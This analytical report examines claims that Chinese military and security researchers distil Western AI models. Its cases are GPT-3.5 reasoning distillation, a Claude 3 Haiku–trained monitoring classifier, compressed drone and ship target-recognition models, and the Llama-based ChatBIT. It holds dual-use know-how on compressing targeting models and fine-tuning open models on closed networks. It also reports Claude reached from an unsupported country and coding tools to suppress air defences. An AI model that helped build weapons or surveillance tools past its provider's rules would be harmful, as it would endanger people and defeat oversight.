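Li and colleagues' headline comparison has a worse problem. They report that their changes raised the teacher's accuracy on AddSub from 76.71% to 91.13%. But the lower figure and the teacher's baselines on the other seven sets match, to the second decimal place, those Ho and colleagues had published for text-davinci-002. The comparison therefore combines the effects of a better method and a newer model, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. The students' gains over the Korean baseline have the same weakness.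 A fairer test compares accuracy before and after choosing only correct examples and changing how the answer is obtained, since the newer model was presumably the teacher both times. These two changes raised accuracy from 83.54% to 91.13% on AddSub, and from 76.35% to 78.68% on Date Understanding.

Cheung writes that the process could "greatly improve" model performance. Li and colleagues use that phrase about the teacher model's output, though they also claim that the student models improved significantly. They acknowledge that the eight solutions to a question were often too similar, so the extra data helped less than they had hoped.

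### Reasoning in general, or skill at particular puzzles

The students mostly learned to solve particular kinds of puzzle. Ho and colleagues trained a separate student for each question set, and Li and colleagues appear to have done the same. Nobody tested the student trained on coin problems with problems about marbles, so the scores don't measure whether its reasoning carried over.

Even within a set, training and test questions can be very similar, because many share a template with only the names and numbers changed, and a random split puts some of each template on both sides. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of this by keeping all questions from one template on the same side of the split. The accuracy of their largest student, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell from 34% to 21% on MultiArith and from 60% to 49% on Date Understanding. Both scores were still well above guessing, so the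 student had learned more than templates. Li and colleagues split their questions at random and did not run this check.

They nevertheless conclude that they have overturned a common belief that only models with tens of billions of parameters can reason. Ho and colleagues had argued more than a year earlier, and more cautiously, that small models can reason too. They suggested that this works because each task covers a limited domain. Planning a police operation would require broad knowledge, and Ho and colleagues suggested that the method may fail on such tasks.

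Another of the Korean results fits less well with the idea that the student learns the teacher's logic. When Ho and colleagues read the teacher's solutions to the date questions, they found faulty reasoning in about 28% of those with the right answer. They removed these by hand and trained new students on the 123 sound solutions that remained. The largest student scored 55%, compared with 60% when trained on all 170 solutions with the right answer. When the number of examples was equal, training on sound solutions worked better, so the student benefited from both good reasoning and more examples.

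### What the technique can do now

Recent work provides much better evidence that general reasoning can transfer, because the student models are newer and have learned far more before distillation starts. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several such models, most with between 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. They collected 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems, of which 22,222 reached the right answer and 25,778 did not. They trained one set of students on the correct solutions and another on the wrong ones.

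On mathematics tests, the students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the others. Both groups also improved in subjects that their training had not covered. These are the percentages for Qwen3-4B-Base, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After correct maths solutions | After wrong maths solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.4 |
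| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.8 | 29.4 | 28.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the student mainly learns to break a problem into parts and keep going, using knowledge it already has. In support, they report that students improve even when they train only on problems they could already solve. They also found that 500 problems with 128 attempted solutions each taught about as much as 16,000 problems with four each.

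Part of the gain in science probably came from learning to finish with a usable answer, since the questions have four options and the untrained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing. After training on correct solutions, another student, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 27.2% to 24.0% in science but rose from 5.6% to 29.4% in programming. The experiments also do not show that a small model can absorb the full reasoning of a leading one, because the teacher was a finished version of Qwen3-4B, no larger than many of its students.

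If the conclusion is right, it explains why Li and colleagues got so little from their method. GPT-2 and T5 had little knowledge to organise and could barely do addition. The basic method has outlasted those student models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes it as an earlier, simpler relative of the current practice of distilling long reasoning into models that give short answers using little compute.

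A modern student model trained on more data can perform well. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), researchers at Alibaba Cloud report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 448,000 examples beat several larger models, including some with 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, science and programming. They argue that most developers focus on rules for filtering solutions and neglect to show the student the full range of the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues had encountered that problem when their eight solutions were too similar.

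*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) adds evidence about a narrower skill, answering before the reasoning is finished, which small models learned from their own outputs. The improvement carried over to tests not used in training, but it nearly vanished when the models had room to reason in full. None of this evidence shows that training makes a small model equal to its teacher.

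A military laboratory could use these methods today without an American teacher model. In *DistillQwen-ThoughtY*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen3 models on reasoning from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and released the models and the collected solutions. Anyone can start from those files and add examples from a specialised field.

The specialised examples would be the difficult part. Li and colleagues needed questions with known answers, which exist for school arithmetic but rarely for tactical decisions. The civilian team at Guizhou Minzu University, which distilled GPT-3.5, kept only solutions that agreed with one another, a check that needs no answer key. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that wrong solutions may do little harm to a student model's step-by-step reasoning, though they would still be a poor source of facts about tactics.

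### Cheung's claim about Western reasoning

Cheung claims that Chinese military scientists systematically capture Western reasoning for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decision-making. In the article carried by AsiaOne, Cheung adds that the papers show researchers trying to move "expensive, proprietary reasoning" into smaller systems they can control.

Li and colleagues did try to move reasoning from an American model into small ones under their control. The reasoning consisted of solutions to simple puzzles, from a model that showed its steps to any paying customer, so it was neither expensive nor secret. None of the three uses that Cheung lists appears in the paper. Li and colleagues write that they chose this model to compare their results with the Korean team's, and they recommend trying stronger ones in future. That shows some interest in better American reasoning, but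 one paper with a single armed police co-author is weak evidence of a systematic military effort.

Civilian research shows more clearly what such an effort might involve. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that in February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A military group could use the same approach to divide tasks among drones or analysts.

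The reasoning of the strongest American models has also become harder to copy directly. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with its full reasoning visible and its weights free to download. A Chinese military laboratory that wants worked reasoning to train on can get it more easily from R1.

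## The North University of China: a text classifier trained with Claude 3 Haiku

Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, to write training examples for a text classifier, which assigns text to categories such as "threat" or "harmless". They proposed the classifier for "social media monitoring and content moderation systems", in Cheung's translation. This is the only example Cheung gives of a Western model distilled for public security purposes.

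The North University of China is a civilian university in Taiyuan, in northern China. It grew out of a school that the Communist Party's Eighth Route Army founded in 1941 to train people for its weapons workshops. Reuters, as carried by Aaj News, says the university has close links to the weapons industry today. Neither Cheung nor Reuters connects the classifier with weapons or reports that any platform or police force has adopted it.

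### Identifying the paper

Cheung's notes mix up three citations, which can be corrected by matching titles to passages. For the classifier, Cheung cites an article on military command systems, which fits a passage about commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships. For that passage, Cheung cites an article on attacking watermarks, which fits a passage on removing watermarks. For the passage on removing watermarks, Cheung cites the only work in the notes about text classification, which fits the classifier.

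The classifier paper is very probably one that Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao published in the Chinese journal *Modern Electronics Technique* (2025, issue 8). This identification is based only on the matching titles.

The paper's title describes classifying "low-resource" text on limited hardware. "Low-resource" usually means that few labelled examples exist, but researchers also use it for languages with little digital text, which in China would include Uyghur and Tibetan. The second meaning would make the proposed monitoring far more troubling. The first is more likely, because Cheung raises the case as a human rights concern and would probably have mentioned minority languages if the paper dealt with them.

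Neither Cheung nor Reuters gives the classifier's size, the number of training examples, the hardware or the test scores, so readers cannot judge from their accounts how well it works.

### Why a large model would train a small one

A platform could have a large model read every post. Anthropic's customer guide *Content moderation* suggests Claude 3 Haiku for this when cost matters, and the newer version suggests Haiku 5.5. Its example is a platform that receives a billion posts a month of 100 characters each. In English that is about 25 billion tokens, which would have cost about $6,250 at Claude 3 Haiku's launch price of $0.25 per million. Each request also needs instructions, which would add another $50,000 a month if they took 200 tokens. Every post would also pass through an American company's servers.

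Running a large open-weight model locally avoids sending the posts abroad but needs expensive hardware. *Small Language Models in the Real World* (2025), a study of text classification in industry, notes that the best local results typically require models such as Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and that companies can rarely dedicate high-memory graphics processors to classification alone. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-70B takes up 140 gigabytes. The standard version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that many developers still use for classification, has 110 million parameters and takes up about 0.2 gigabytes.

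Small models need good examples to learn from. The study found that BERT-like models often do poorly when labelled text is scarce, and *Curate-Train-Refine* (2026) describes the same trade-off: large models are slow and costly to run, while compact ones need carefully prepared training data. A large model can supply that data once, and the small model can then be used for daily work.

The usual procedure is as follows:

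1. The developers define the categories.
2. They ask the large model to write posts that belong in each one, varying the topic and tone.
3. They remove duplicates and posts that do not fit their category.
4. They train the small model to predict the category from the post.
5. They test it on real posts that people have labelled.

Writing 10,000 posts of 50 tokens each with Claude 3 Haiku would have cost about $1.13, assuming 200 tokens of instructions per request. The researchers may have used more or longer posts, but money would hardly have limited them.

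The categories can be hard to separate. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a comment says the main actor in a film "really killed it", which is praise. Another comment tells someone to delete a post "or you better hide", which is a threat although it names no violent act. A classifier trained only to look for violent words would get both wrong. A large model can write hundreds of similar pairs to teach the small model to use the surrounding words.

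Cheung quotes the researchers' name for their method, "multi-objective knowledge distillation", which suggests that the student had several goals to meet at once. A typical loss of this kind is:

loss = w₁ · (error on the labels) + w₂ · (distance from the teacher's probabilities) + w₃ · (distance from the teacher's internal values)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each goal. Claude 3 Haiku could supply training data only for the first goal, because Anthropic's API returned text and no probabilities. If the researchers used the other two, they must have had a second teacher model whose internals they could read, perhaps a larger open-weight classifier that they had first trained on Claude's examples. They may instead have meant something simpler by the name, such as training for several classification tasks together.

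Examples written by a model also tend to be tidier than real posts. Chinese internet users often get round censorship with words that sound like the forbidden ones. The best-known is "river crab", which in Chinese sounds almost like "harmonise", the official euphemism for censoring. A classifier trained on straightforward posts about censorship would miss a post that used "river crab" instead. If the researchers tested it on more posts written by Claude, the scores would not show this weakness.

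Other Chinese researchers have used American models in the same way for harmless purposes. In *Enhancing Small Model Performance in Educational Classification Tasks through Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3 as teacher models to train BERT models of three sizes for tasks in education. They too did this because of the cost of running large models.

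### The American companies' rules

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever listed China among the countries where it offers its services. The North University researchers were therefore outside the permitted area whatever they were building. Other rules depend on the purpose of the work, and several came into force only after the research:

| Company | Rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use of outputs to develop competing models | Since at least March 2023 |
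| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | Until January 2024 |
| OpenAI | Blocking of API traffic from unsupported countries | Since July 2024 |
| OpenAI | No national security or intelligence use without approval | Since October 2025 |
| Anthropic | No training of competing models without permission | Since before Claude 3 Haiku's release in March 2024 |
| Anthropic | No surveillance of people without consent, and no censorship for governments | Since at least June 2024 |
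| Anthropic | No service to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate | Since September 2025 |

OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Anthropic's reasons for its 2025 rule on ownership included the risk that Chinese-controlled companies would distil its models, and Chinese laws that can force companies to help the intelligence services. The classifier paper appeared before that rule, which added no restrictions for a university inside China.

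Cheung compares the older Xidian paper, from May 2024, with OpenAI's current policies, including the requirement of approval for national security work, but that policy dates from 29 October 2025. The researchers could only have broken the rules in force at the time, and their puzzles about marbles and coins would not have counted as military use even under the ban that ended in January 2024. Unit 96941 may have broken none of OpenAI's rules, because those rules bind its customers and the unit may only have downloaded GPT-3.5's answers from a public website.

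It is also doubtful whether a small classifier "competes" with a general-purpose model. Since 2023, OpenAI's business terms have expressly allowed customers to train classifiers on its models' outputs, provided they do not sell or distribute the classifiers to others. A company in a supported country could have run much the same experiment with GPT-3.5. The clearest breach of Anthropic's terms was accessing Claude from China. The proposed use might also have broken Anthropic's rules on surveillance and censorship, depending on who would run the system and what it would look for. Anthropic sells Claude for ordinary moderation, such as removing threats from a discussion forum.

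Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University whose article Cheung summarises, considers the clauses against distillation practically unenforceable. Han argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, while distillation takes what a model does. Han also proposes that China let its developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. The copyright argument has some force, but the clauses are contract terms. An American company can close a customer's account without going to court, although this does not recover the answers the customer has already collected.

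Some Chinese military users have gained access to Claude despite China's exclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that the model coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and drafted specifications for anti-torpedo work. If the report is right, the rules did not stop this work before Claude had done it.

### What safeguards a classifier can lose

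Anthropic warned Reuters that lost safeguards could move sensitive capabilities to models beyond its control. This warning is reasonable for student models that write text. Some of Claude's safeguards are behaviours it learned in training, such as refusing to help make a weapon. Others are systems on Anthropic's servers that check requests and replies or look for suspicious accounts. A set of 10,000 helpful answers about chemistry contains no refusals, so a student model trained on it is unlikely to learn to refuse. Training on the answers also doesn't copy the systems on Anthropic's servers.

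This has a limit, because a student model cannot copy an answer that the teacher refused to give. But it may still produce some dangerous answers by combining harmless ones with what it learned in earlier training. The risk therefore grows with the ability of the model the developer starts from.

A classifier outputs only a probability for each category, whatever anyone asks it. It cannot explain how to make a bomb, so it does not need to be able to refuse. The student models in the other two cases with American teacher models could write text, but one described computer code and the other solved school puzzles. None of the three cases shows a student model gaining a dangerous ability from Claude or GPT-3.5 because a safeguard was lost.

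Anthropic cannot supervise how people use the North University's classifier. In its guide, Anthropic lets customers change the list of categories and suggests adding "underage posting" as an example. An operator could as easily add "criticism of local officials". If a police force used Claude for this, Anthropic might notice from the requests and close the account, but it would not see posts sent to a classifier on the police force's own computer.

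Claude's safeguards would probably not have stopped the researchers from making the training data either. A request for 20 angry posts about a mayor could come from a novelist, a moderator or a censor, and the posts are harmless. Claude might have refused to write explicit threats or hate speech, which would have left the classifier with fewer examples of the content that moderators most want to find. In that case the safeguards would have hindered moderation, the more defensible use, more than censorship.

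Small classifiers also make mistakes, and these add up across many posts. Suppose one in a thousand of the billion monthly posts is a real threat, and a classifier catches 90% of threats but wrongly flags 2% of other posts. It would flag 900,000 threats and almost 20 million harmless posts, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. Police who acted on its scores alone would mostly investigate people who had threatened nobody. A large model makes such mistakes too, but an operator can ask it for reasons and check them, while the classifier gives only a score.

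## Drones and naval targets: compressing image models for small hardware

The papers closest to weapons have the weakest connection to American chatbots, and Reuters describes two of them. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could run it. According to the version of the report in Aaj News, the drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even with its communications cut. In a 2026 study, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, a PLA research institution, ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Reuters gives no title, author or test score for either paper, and names no American model whose outputs were used for training.

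### Why a drone needs a small model

A drone that sends its video to a large model on the ground depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Even a working link adds delay, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. Running the model on board solves both problems, but a drone has little power or memory to spare. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts, several times what a small quadcopter needs to stay in the air. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-invariant Progressive Knowledge Distillation for UAV-based Object Detection*, say that developers of object detectors for drones often use distillation because computing power is limited.

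Unmanned submarines have even less contact with the outside world. *Research on Rapid Detection of Underwater Targets* (2024) lists weak communications and a small energy supply among their main constraints. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so submerged vehicles usually communicate by sound, at perhaps 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to send, while a 100-byte message giving a ship's type and position takes less than a tenth of a second. A submarine that can identify ships itself can send the message instead of the photograph.

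### How developers compress a model they control

Developers make a model smaller by choosing a small network or cutting parts out of a large one. They then use distillation, with the large network as the teacher, to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Survey on knowledge distillation in object detection* (Wang, Li and Pan, 2026), from the PLA's Army Engineering University, describes distillation this way. The gains are often modest. In *RDR-KD* (2024), a project at the Beijing Institute of Technology, distillation improved a small drone detector's average precision, the usual measure of accuracy in finding objects, by 3.3%.

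The teacher is normally the developers' own model or one they have downloaded, so they can read everything inside it. *YolovN-CBi* (2025), on spotting small drones, uses two versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. The teacher, YOLOv5m, has about 21 million parameters, and the student, YOLOv5n, has about 2 million. The researchers tried three ways of training it:

- **Matching the outputs.** The student imitates the teacher's scores, as in the older form of distillation that Hinton and colleagues described.
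- **Matching the internal values.** The student imitates the numbers that the teacher computes on the way to its answer, which register edges, textures and shapes.
- **Fooling a discriminator.** Another network, the discriminator, tries to tell the teacher's internal values from the student's, and the student learns to make them indistinguishable.

Researchers call the last method "adversarial" because it trains two networks against each other. US officials use "adversarial distillation" differently, to mean distillation that breaks a company's terms, so a paper with that phrase in its title may not involve any breach.

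A typical loss for matching internal values is:

loss = detection error + b · (1/N) · Σ_i (f_i,teacher − f_i,student)²

The f's are the N internal values, and b sets how much they count. Suppose a distant boat produces values of 0.9 and 0.2 in the teacher but 0.3 and 0.2 in the student. The differences are 0.6 and 0, so the average of their squares is 0.18. Training will raise the student's first value, so the student will react more strongly to similar boats.

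Users of closed models cannot see these internal values. A Chinese laboratory could still use one, such as GPT-4o, to label photographs, but it would have to send the photographs to an American company. For finding ships, a large detector trained on labelled pictures of ships is a more natural teacher model.

### The defence university's drone paper

Reuters is probably describing *Fusion of visible and infrared images of ground targets* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). Tong and colleagues, all at the National University of Defence Technology, used distillation to make an image model light enough for a drone's computer. However, their abstract does not mention navigation, targeting or lost communications, and the university may have published similar work that year.

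Their model merges two pictures of the same scene into one. An ordinary camera provides the detail, and an infrared camera shows heat, such as that of a warm engine under trees. The model does not recognise anything in the merged picture, so a drone would need a separate detector to find a vehicle.

Three of the five researchers had already published the method in English in *Lightweight Infrared and Visible Image Fusion via Adaptive DenseNet with Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Su and colleagues, 2023). Their main teacher model was SeAFusion, which researchers at Wuhan University published in 2022. The student model in the 2024 paper has exactly the same size and speed as the one distilled from SeAFusion, so it was very likely distilled from the same Chinese model.

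The researchers collected 3,288 pairs of visible and infrared images of roads, car parks, forests and buildings. They merged each pair with SeAFusion, the teacher model, and trained the student to reproduce the merged pictures. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, as in distillation from a closed model. But the researchers ran the teacher themselves, and each output was a whole picture, which contains far more information than a word.

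They also automated the choice of the student's size. The network can have two to five main layers and one of four widths, which makes 16 possible sizes. The search starts near the middle, then moves to a smaller network if the result is good enough or a larger one if it isn't, halving the remaining options each time. For SeAFusion, the search selected four layers.

| Measure | SeAFusion | Student |
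|---|---|---|
| Size | 667 KB | 77 KB |
| Time to merge one pair | 4 ms | 0.95 ms |
| The same step on a small onboard computer | 29.4 ms | 7.6 ms |
| Edge detail kept (Qabf, higher is better) | 0.560 | 0.532 |
| Structural similarity (SSIM, higher is better) | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Information kept (MI, higher is better) | 3.17 | 3.43 |

At four bytes per parameter, 77 KB holds about 19,000 parameters, whereas Unit 96941's code summariser had 350 million. The student model did slightly worse than its teacher on 12 of the 17 quality measures and better on the other five.

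The student would take longer on a drone than the 0.95 milliseconds that the 2024 abstract also reports. It took 7.6 milliseconds on the Jetson Xavier NX, an Nvidia computer for robots and drones, and this was only one step of the process. Preparing the images, merging them, detecting objects, removing duplicate detections and displaying the result took a total of 235 milliseconds with the original model and 213 with the student. Without the display step, which a drone flying alone would not need, the student raised the speed from 7.0 to 8.3 images per second, compared with 25 or 30 in ordinary video.

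Detection alone took 76 milliseconds, so doubling its speed would have saved nearly twice as much time as replacing the merging model did. At eight images a second, a drone could probably still follow a lorry, so Reuters' phrase "in real time" is defensible, but little of that speed came from distillation.

### Recognising targets at sea

Reuters describes the Academy of Military Sciences study in one sentence. It does not name the teacher or student model, describe the images, report the accuracy or say whether the researchers started from a Western design. A closed American model would be an odd choice of teacher for this task, but the description does not rule one out.

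"Tactical hardware" in a simulated operation may mean that a real military computer processed recorded or artificial images while software simulated the movements of the ships and drones. Such a test can show that a model runs fast enough on that computer, but it shows much less about whether the model would recognise a real warship through spray and glare, or ignore a decoy.

*Edge Deployment of SAR Ship Detection Network Based on Lossless Model Compression*, a Chinese paper, describes compressing a model for a similar task, finding ships in radar images. The researchers started with YOLOv5s, which has about 7 million parameters. They removed the network channels that contributed least (pruning) and used distillation to preserve accuracy. They also stored many of the remaining numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), which saves memory and energy.

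| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 7 million | about 1.4 million |
| Average precision | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Images per second | 61 | 208 |
| Power | 15.9 watts | 6.2 watts |

(The earlier speed and power follow from the improvements that the researchers report.)

Each image therefore took almost nine times less energy, with hardly any loss of accuracy on this test. But the test set is a small public collection on which the original network scored 0.98, so it may be too easy to show how much accuracy compression would lose in a crowded harbour. The network also only finds ships, while a military system would have to distinguish a destroyer from a ferry.

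This requires labelled pictures of foreign military equipment, which are harder to obtain than a teacher model. *Toward Optical Military Targets*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues, presents a set of such images and a lightweight detector. The team comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology, a civilian university with strong defence ties, and several other organisations, including two aerospace institutes.

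Another public set, MAR20, shows 20 types of American and Russian military aircraft, including the F-22 and the B-52. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multi-stage distillation for incremental detection of time-sensitive targets in UAV images*, a paper from the missile engineering college of the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering. A "time-sensitive" target is one that an attacker has only a short time to hit, often because it can move. One project that funded the work is on recognising distant groups of ships in infrared images, and another is on drones that navigate by sight under interference.

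This is more plainly military than merging two pictures, but it uses distillation to preserve what a detector has already learned, rather than to shrink a model or copy a foreign one. A detector that learns new types of aircraft tends to forget the old ones, so Cheng and colleagues use the old version as a teacher that the new version has to keep matching on the old types. They tested this on satellite pictures from MAR20 and one other dataset, without flying a drone either.

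### Western designs and American chips

Several of these papers use Western network designs, though none is known to involve a closed American model. The defence university's student model is a DenseNet, a design that researchers at Cornell University, Tsinghua University and Facebook published in 2016. Joseph Redmon and colleagues introduced YOLO at the University of Washington in 2015. Redmon stopped doing computer-vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy.

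Anyone can build a model from a published design without an account, and the design's inventors cannot see who does so or stop them. If developers start from YOLO's downloadable weights, the new model also keeps what the old one learned in training. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, supplies distillation software as well. According to *Knowledge Distillation*, its guide for the newer YOLO26 models, a developer only has to add the teacher model's name to the training command.

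Countries under much heavier sanctions can use these designs too. *A Novel Compression Framework for YOLOv8* (2025), from an Iranian university, cut a drone detector from 25.85 million parameters to 6.85 million and raised its speed from 26 to 45 images per second. Chinese researchers see such engineering as a national strength. In *Airborne electro-optical target recognition algorithms*, Huang, Zhang and Weng (2025) compare Chinese research with foreign, mainly American, research and credit China with improving mainstream designs for small targets and producing many efficient networks for small computers.

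Washington could restrict the hardware more easily than any other American contribution. The defence university researchers tested their model on an Nvidia computer, and the radar project used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running models quickly. But even the dependence on Nvidia is limited, since Huawei and other Chinese companies sell small AI computers, and a 77 KB model could run on almost any of them.

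### Street cameras

China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned defence electronics company, has applied the same approach to surveillance. According to Cheung, engineers at its smart city institute distilled large security models to run on processors inside street cameras, which could then pick out individual faces in a crowd in poor light. Cheung's source is a three-page, single-author article by Liu Wei from May 2025. Cheung does not name the teacher model, but writes that most public security research of this kind appears to distil Chinese models.

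A street camera has mains power and a cable, so the reasons for shrinking its model differ from those for a drone. If 10,000 cameras each send video at 4 megabits per second, the network has to carry 40 gigabits per second, and a data centre has to analyse it all. Cameras that recognise faces themselves can send just a time, a place and a match. This makes it cheaper to watch more streets, and recognition can continue when a cable is cut or the data centre is overloaded, as long as the camera has the list of faces to look for.

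Cheung does not make clear whether any city has installed these cameras or how often they identify the wrong person. Mistakes would matter more in a city than in a laboratory test. A camera that scans 50,000 people a day and wrongly matches one in a thousand would produce 50 false matches a day.

### State support for lightweight models

Chinese authorities use subsidies and research grants to promote this work, which they call "model lightweighting", and edge computing, which means processing data on the device that collects it. Reuters does not name the funding programmes or say how much they pay.

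According to the papers' funding notes, Tong and colleagues had grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, and from Hunan province's scheme for postgraduates. Cheng and colleagues had money from the same foundation and from Shaanxi province. A military equipment research project appears to have funded *Lightweight Research on Ship Target Detection in Large-scale SAR Images* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University. They list marine rescue, port reconnaissance and the defence of territorial waters as uses for ship detection.

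US export controls on advanced chips give Chinese developers a good reason to use less computing power in data centres. The controls explain the drone work less well, because American drones have the same limits on weight, power and communications and also need small models.

Much of this work also has civilian uses. *Robust aerial person detection* (2024) describes a lightweight model that finds people in aerial images and was tested partly on images made for search and rescue. The same model could help a drone find a lost hiker or a soldier in a field.

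## ChatBIT: a military chatbot built on Meta's Llama

A group that wants an American language model on its own closed network can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it instead of distilling one. Six Chinese researchers did this to make ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence, which they described in a defence journal in June 2024. It became widely known on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported on it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024).

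Two of the six worked for the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Three others, including the first-listed author, Zhang Huaping, were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university with strong defence ties. Its initials presumably gave the chatbot its name. The sixth was at Minzu University of China, also civilian. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) attributes ChatBIT to the academy, but judging by the author list, it looks more like a university project with military partners.

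Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted to help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. They argued that existing language models invent facts too often to be used directly for this work. To build ChatBIT, they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, to answer military questions, using about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. According to Reuters, they hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, and did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

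Reuters reports that ChatBIT was built on Llama 2 13B but dates that model's release to February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama. Llama 2 came out that July. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract, so they almost certainly used the original, which was 16 months old when their paper appeared.

### What the researchers measured

The abstract compares ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B. Researchers at Berkeley and other American universities had made Vicuna from the same Llama model, by training it on about 70,000 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. Vicuna was therefore itself a distillation of ChatGPT. ChatBIT scored higher on four measures of how closely a model's answer matches a reference answer:

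| Measure | What must match | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Runs of one to four words | 2.39 |
| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of neighbouring words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words in the same order | 1.59 |

These measures are poor at detecting false statements. The usual formula for ROUGE-1 is 2m / (r + c), where m is the number of matching words, r the length of the reference answer and c the length of the model's answer. If the reference is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", the false answer "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres" matches seven of the eight words and scores 14/16, or 0.88. The correct answer "It can hit targets up to 300 km away" matches only the number and scores 2/17, or 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but a model could score higher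 than Vicuna while inventing just as many facts.

Fine-tuning on military dialogues also taught ChatBIT the usual length and phrasing of such answers, which would bring its wording closer to similar reference answers even if it were no more accurate. Llama was trained mostly on English text, and ChatBIT had probably been trained on much more Chinese than Vicuna. Given these advantages, leads of about two or three points are small. A comparison with a Chinese model, such as Alibaba's Qwen-14B, released in September 2023, would have been more useful, but the abstract reports none.

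Cheung relays two examples from the body of the paper. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. ChatBIT also gave an in-depth answer to a question about how to measure a weapon's contribution to combat power, while Vicuna's answer was superficial. According to Cheung, the academy's experts argue that this performance makes ChatBIT ready for military question-answering and operational support. Two examples chosen by the model's developers cannot show that, and the first concerns work that the laboratory describes on its public website.

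Both Reuters and Cheung made ChatBIT sound stronger by describing its competitors as roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The figure comes from a test by Vicuna's developers, who called the test unscientific. The 90% was relative to the ordinary ChatGPT of early 2023 rather than GPT-4, which was used as the judge.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is between two different stages of training. Llama had already learned from about a trillion tokens. ChatBIT's developers only had to adapt it, and 100,000 examples is a normal amount for that, more than Vicuna's developers used. Pineau's doubt about what the researchers achieved is still reasonable because of how they tested the model.

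### From a download to a closed network

Anyone with some programming experience can repeat the basic procedure:

1. **Download the weights.** At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.
2. **Carry the file to the closed network**, along with free software for training and running models.
3. **Prepare examples**, each consisting of a question and a good answer. Since they never leave the network, they can include secret documents.
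4. **Fine-tune the model** to predict each answer token by token. The loss is the same as in distillation from text, except that the answers can come from any source.
5. **Compress the result.** Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 reduces the file to 6.5 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming graphics card, usually with little loss of quality.
6. **Connect it to users.** An analyst types a question, and a computer in the same building answers.

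The fourth step used to require expensive hardware. Changing all 13 billion parameters takes roughly 200 gigabytes of graphics memory, because the software keeps several working values for each one. Cheung describes a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), citing the ChatBIT paper. It leaves each of the model's large grids of numbers, W, as it is and adds a correction made from two much thinner grids:

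new W = W + B × A

If B is a column containing 1 and 2, and A is a row containing 0.1, 0 and 0.3, multiplying them gives a grid of six corrections, with 0.1, 0 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.2, 0 and 0.6 in the second. This takes five numbers instead of six, and the difference grows with the size of the grid. Many of the grids in LLaMA-13B have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, training has to find only 81,920 numbers for each grid, about 0.3% as many.

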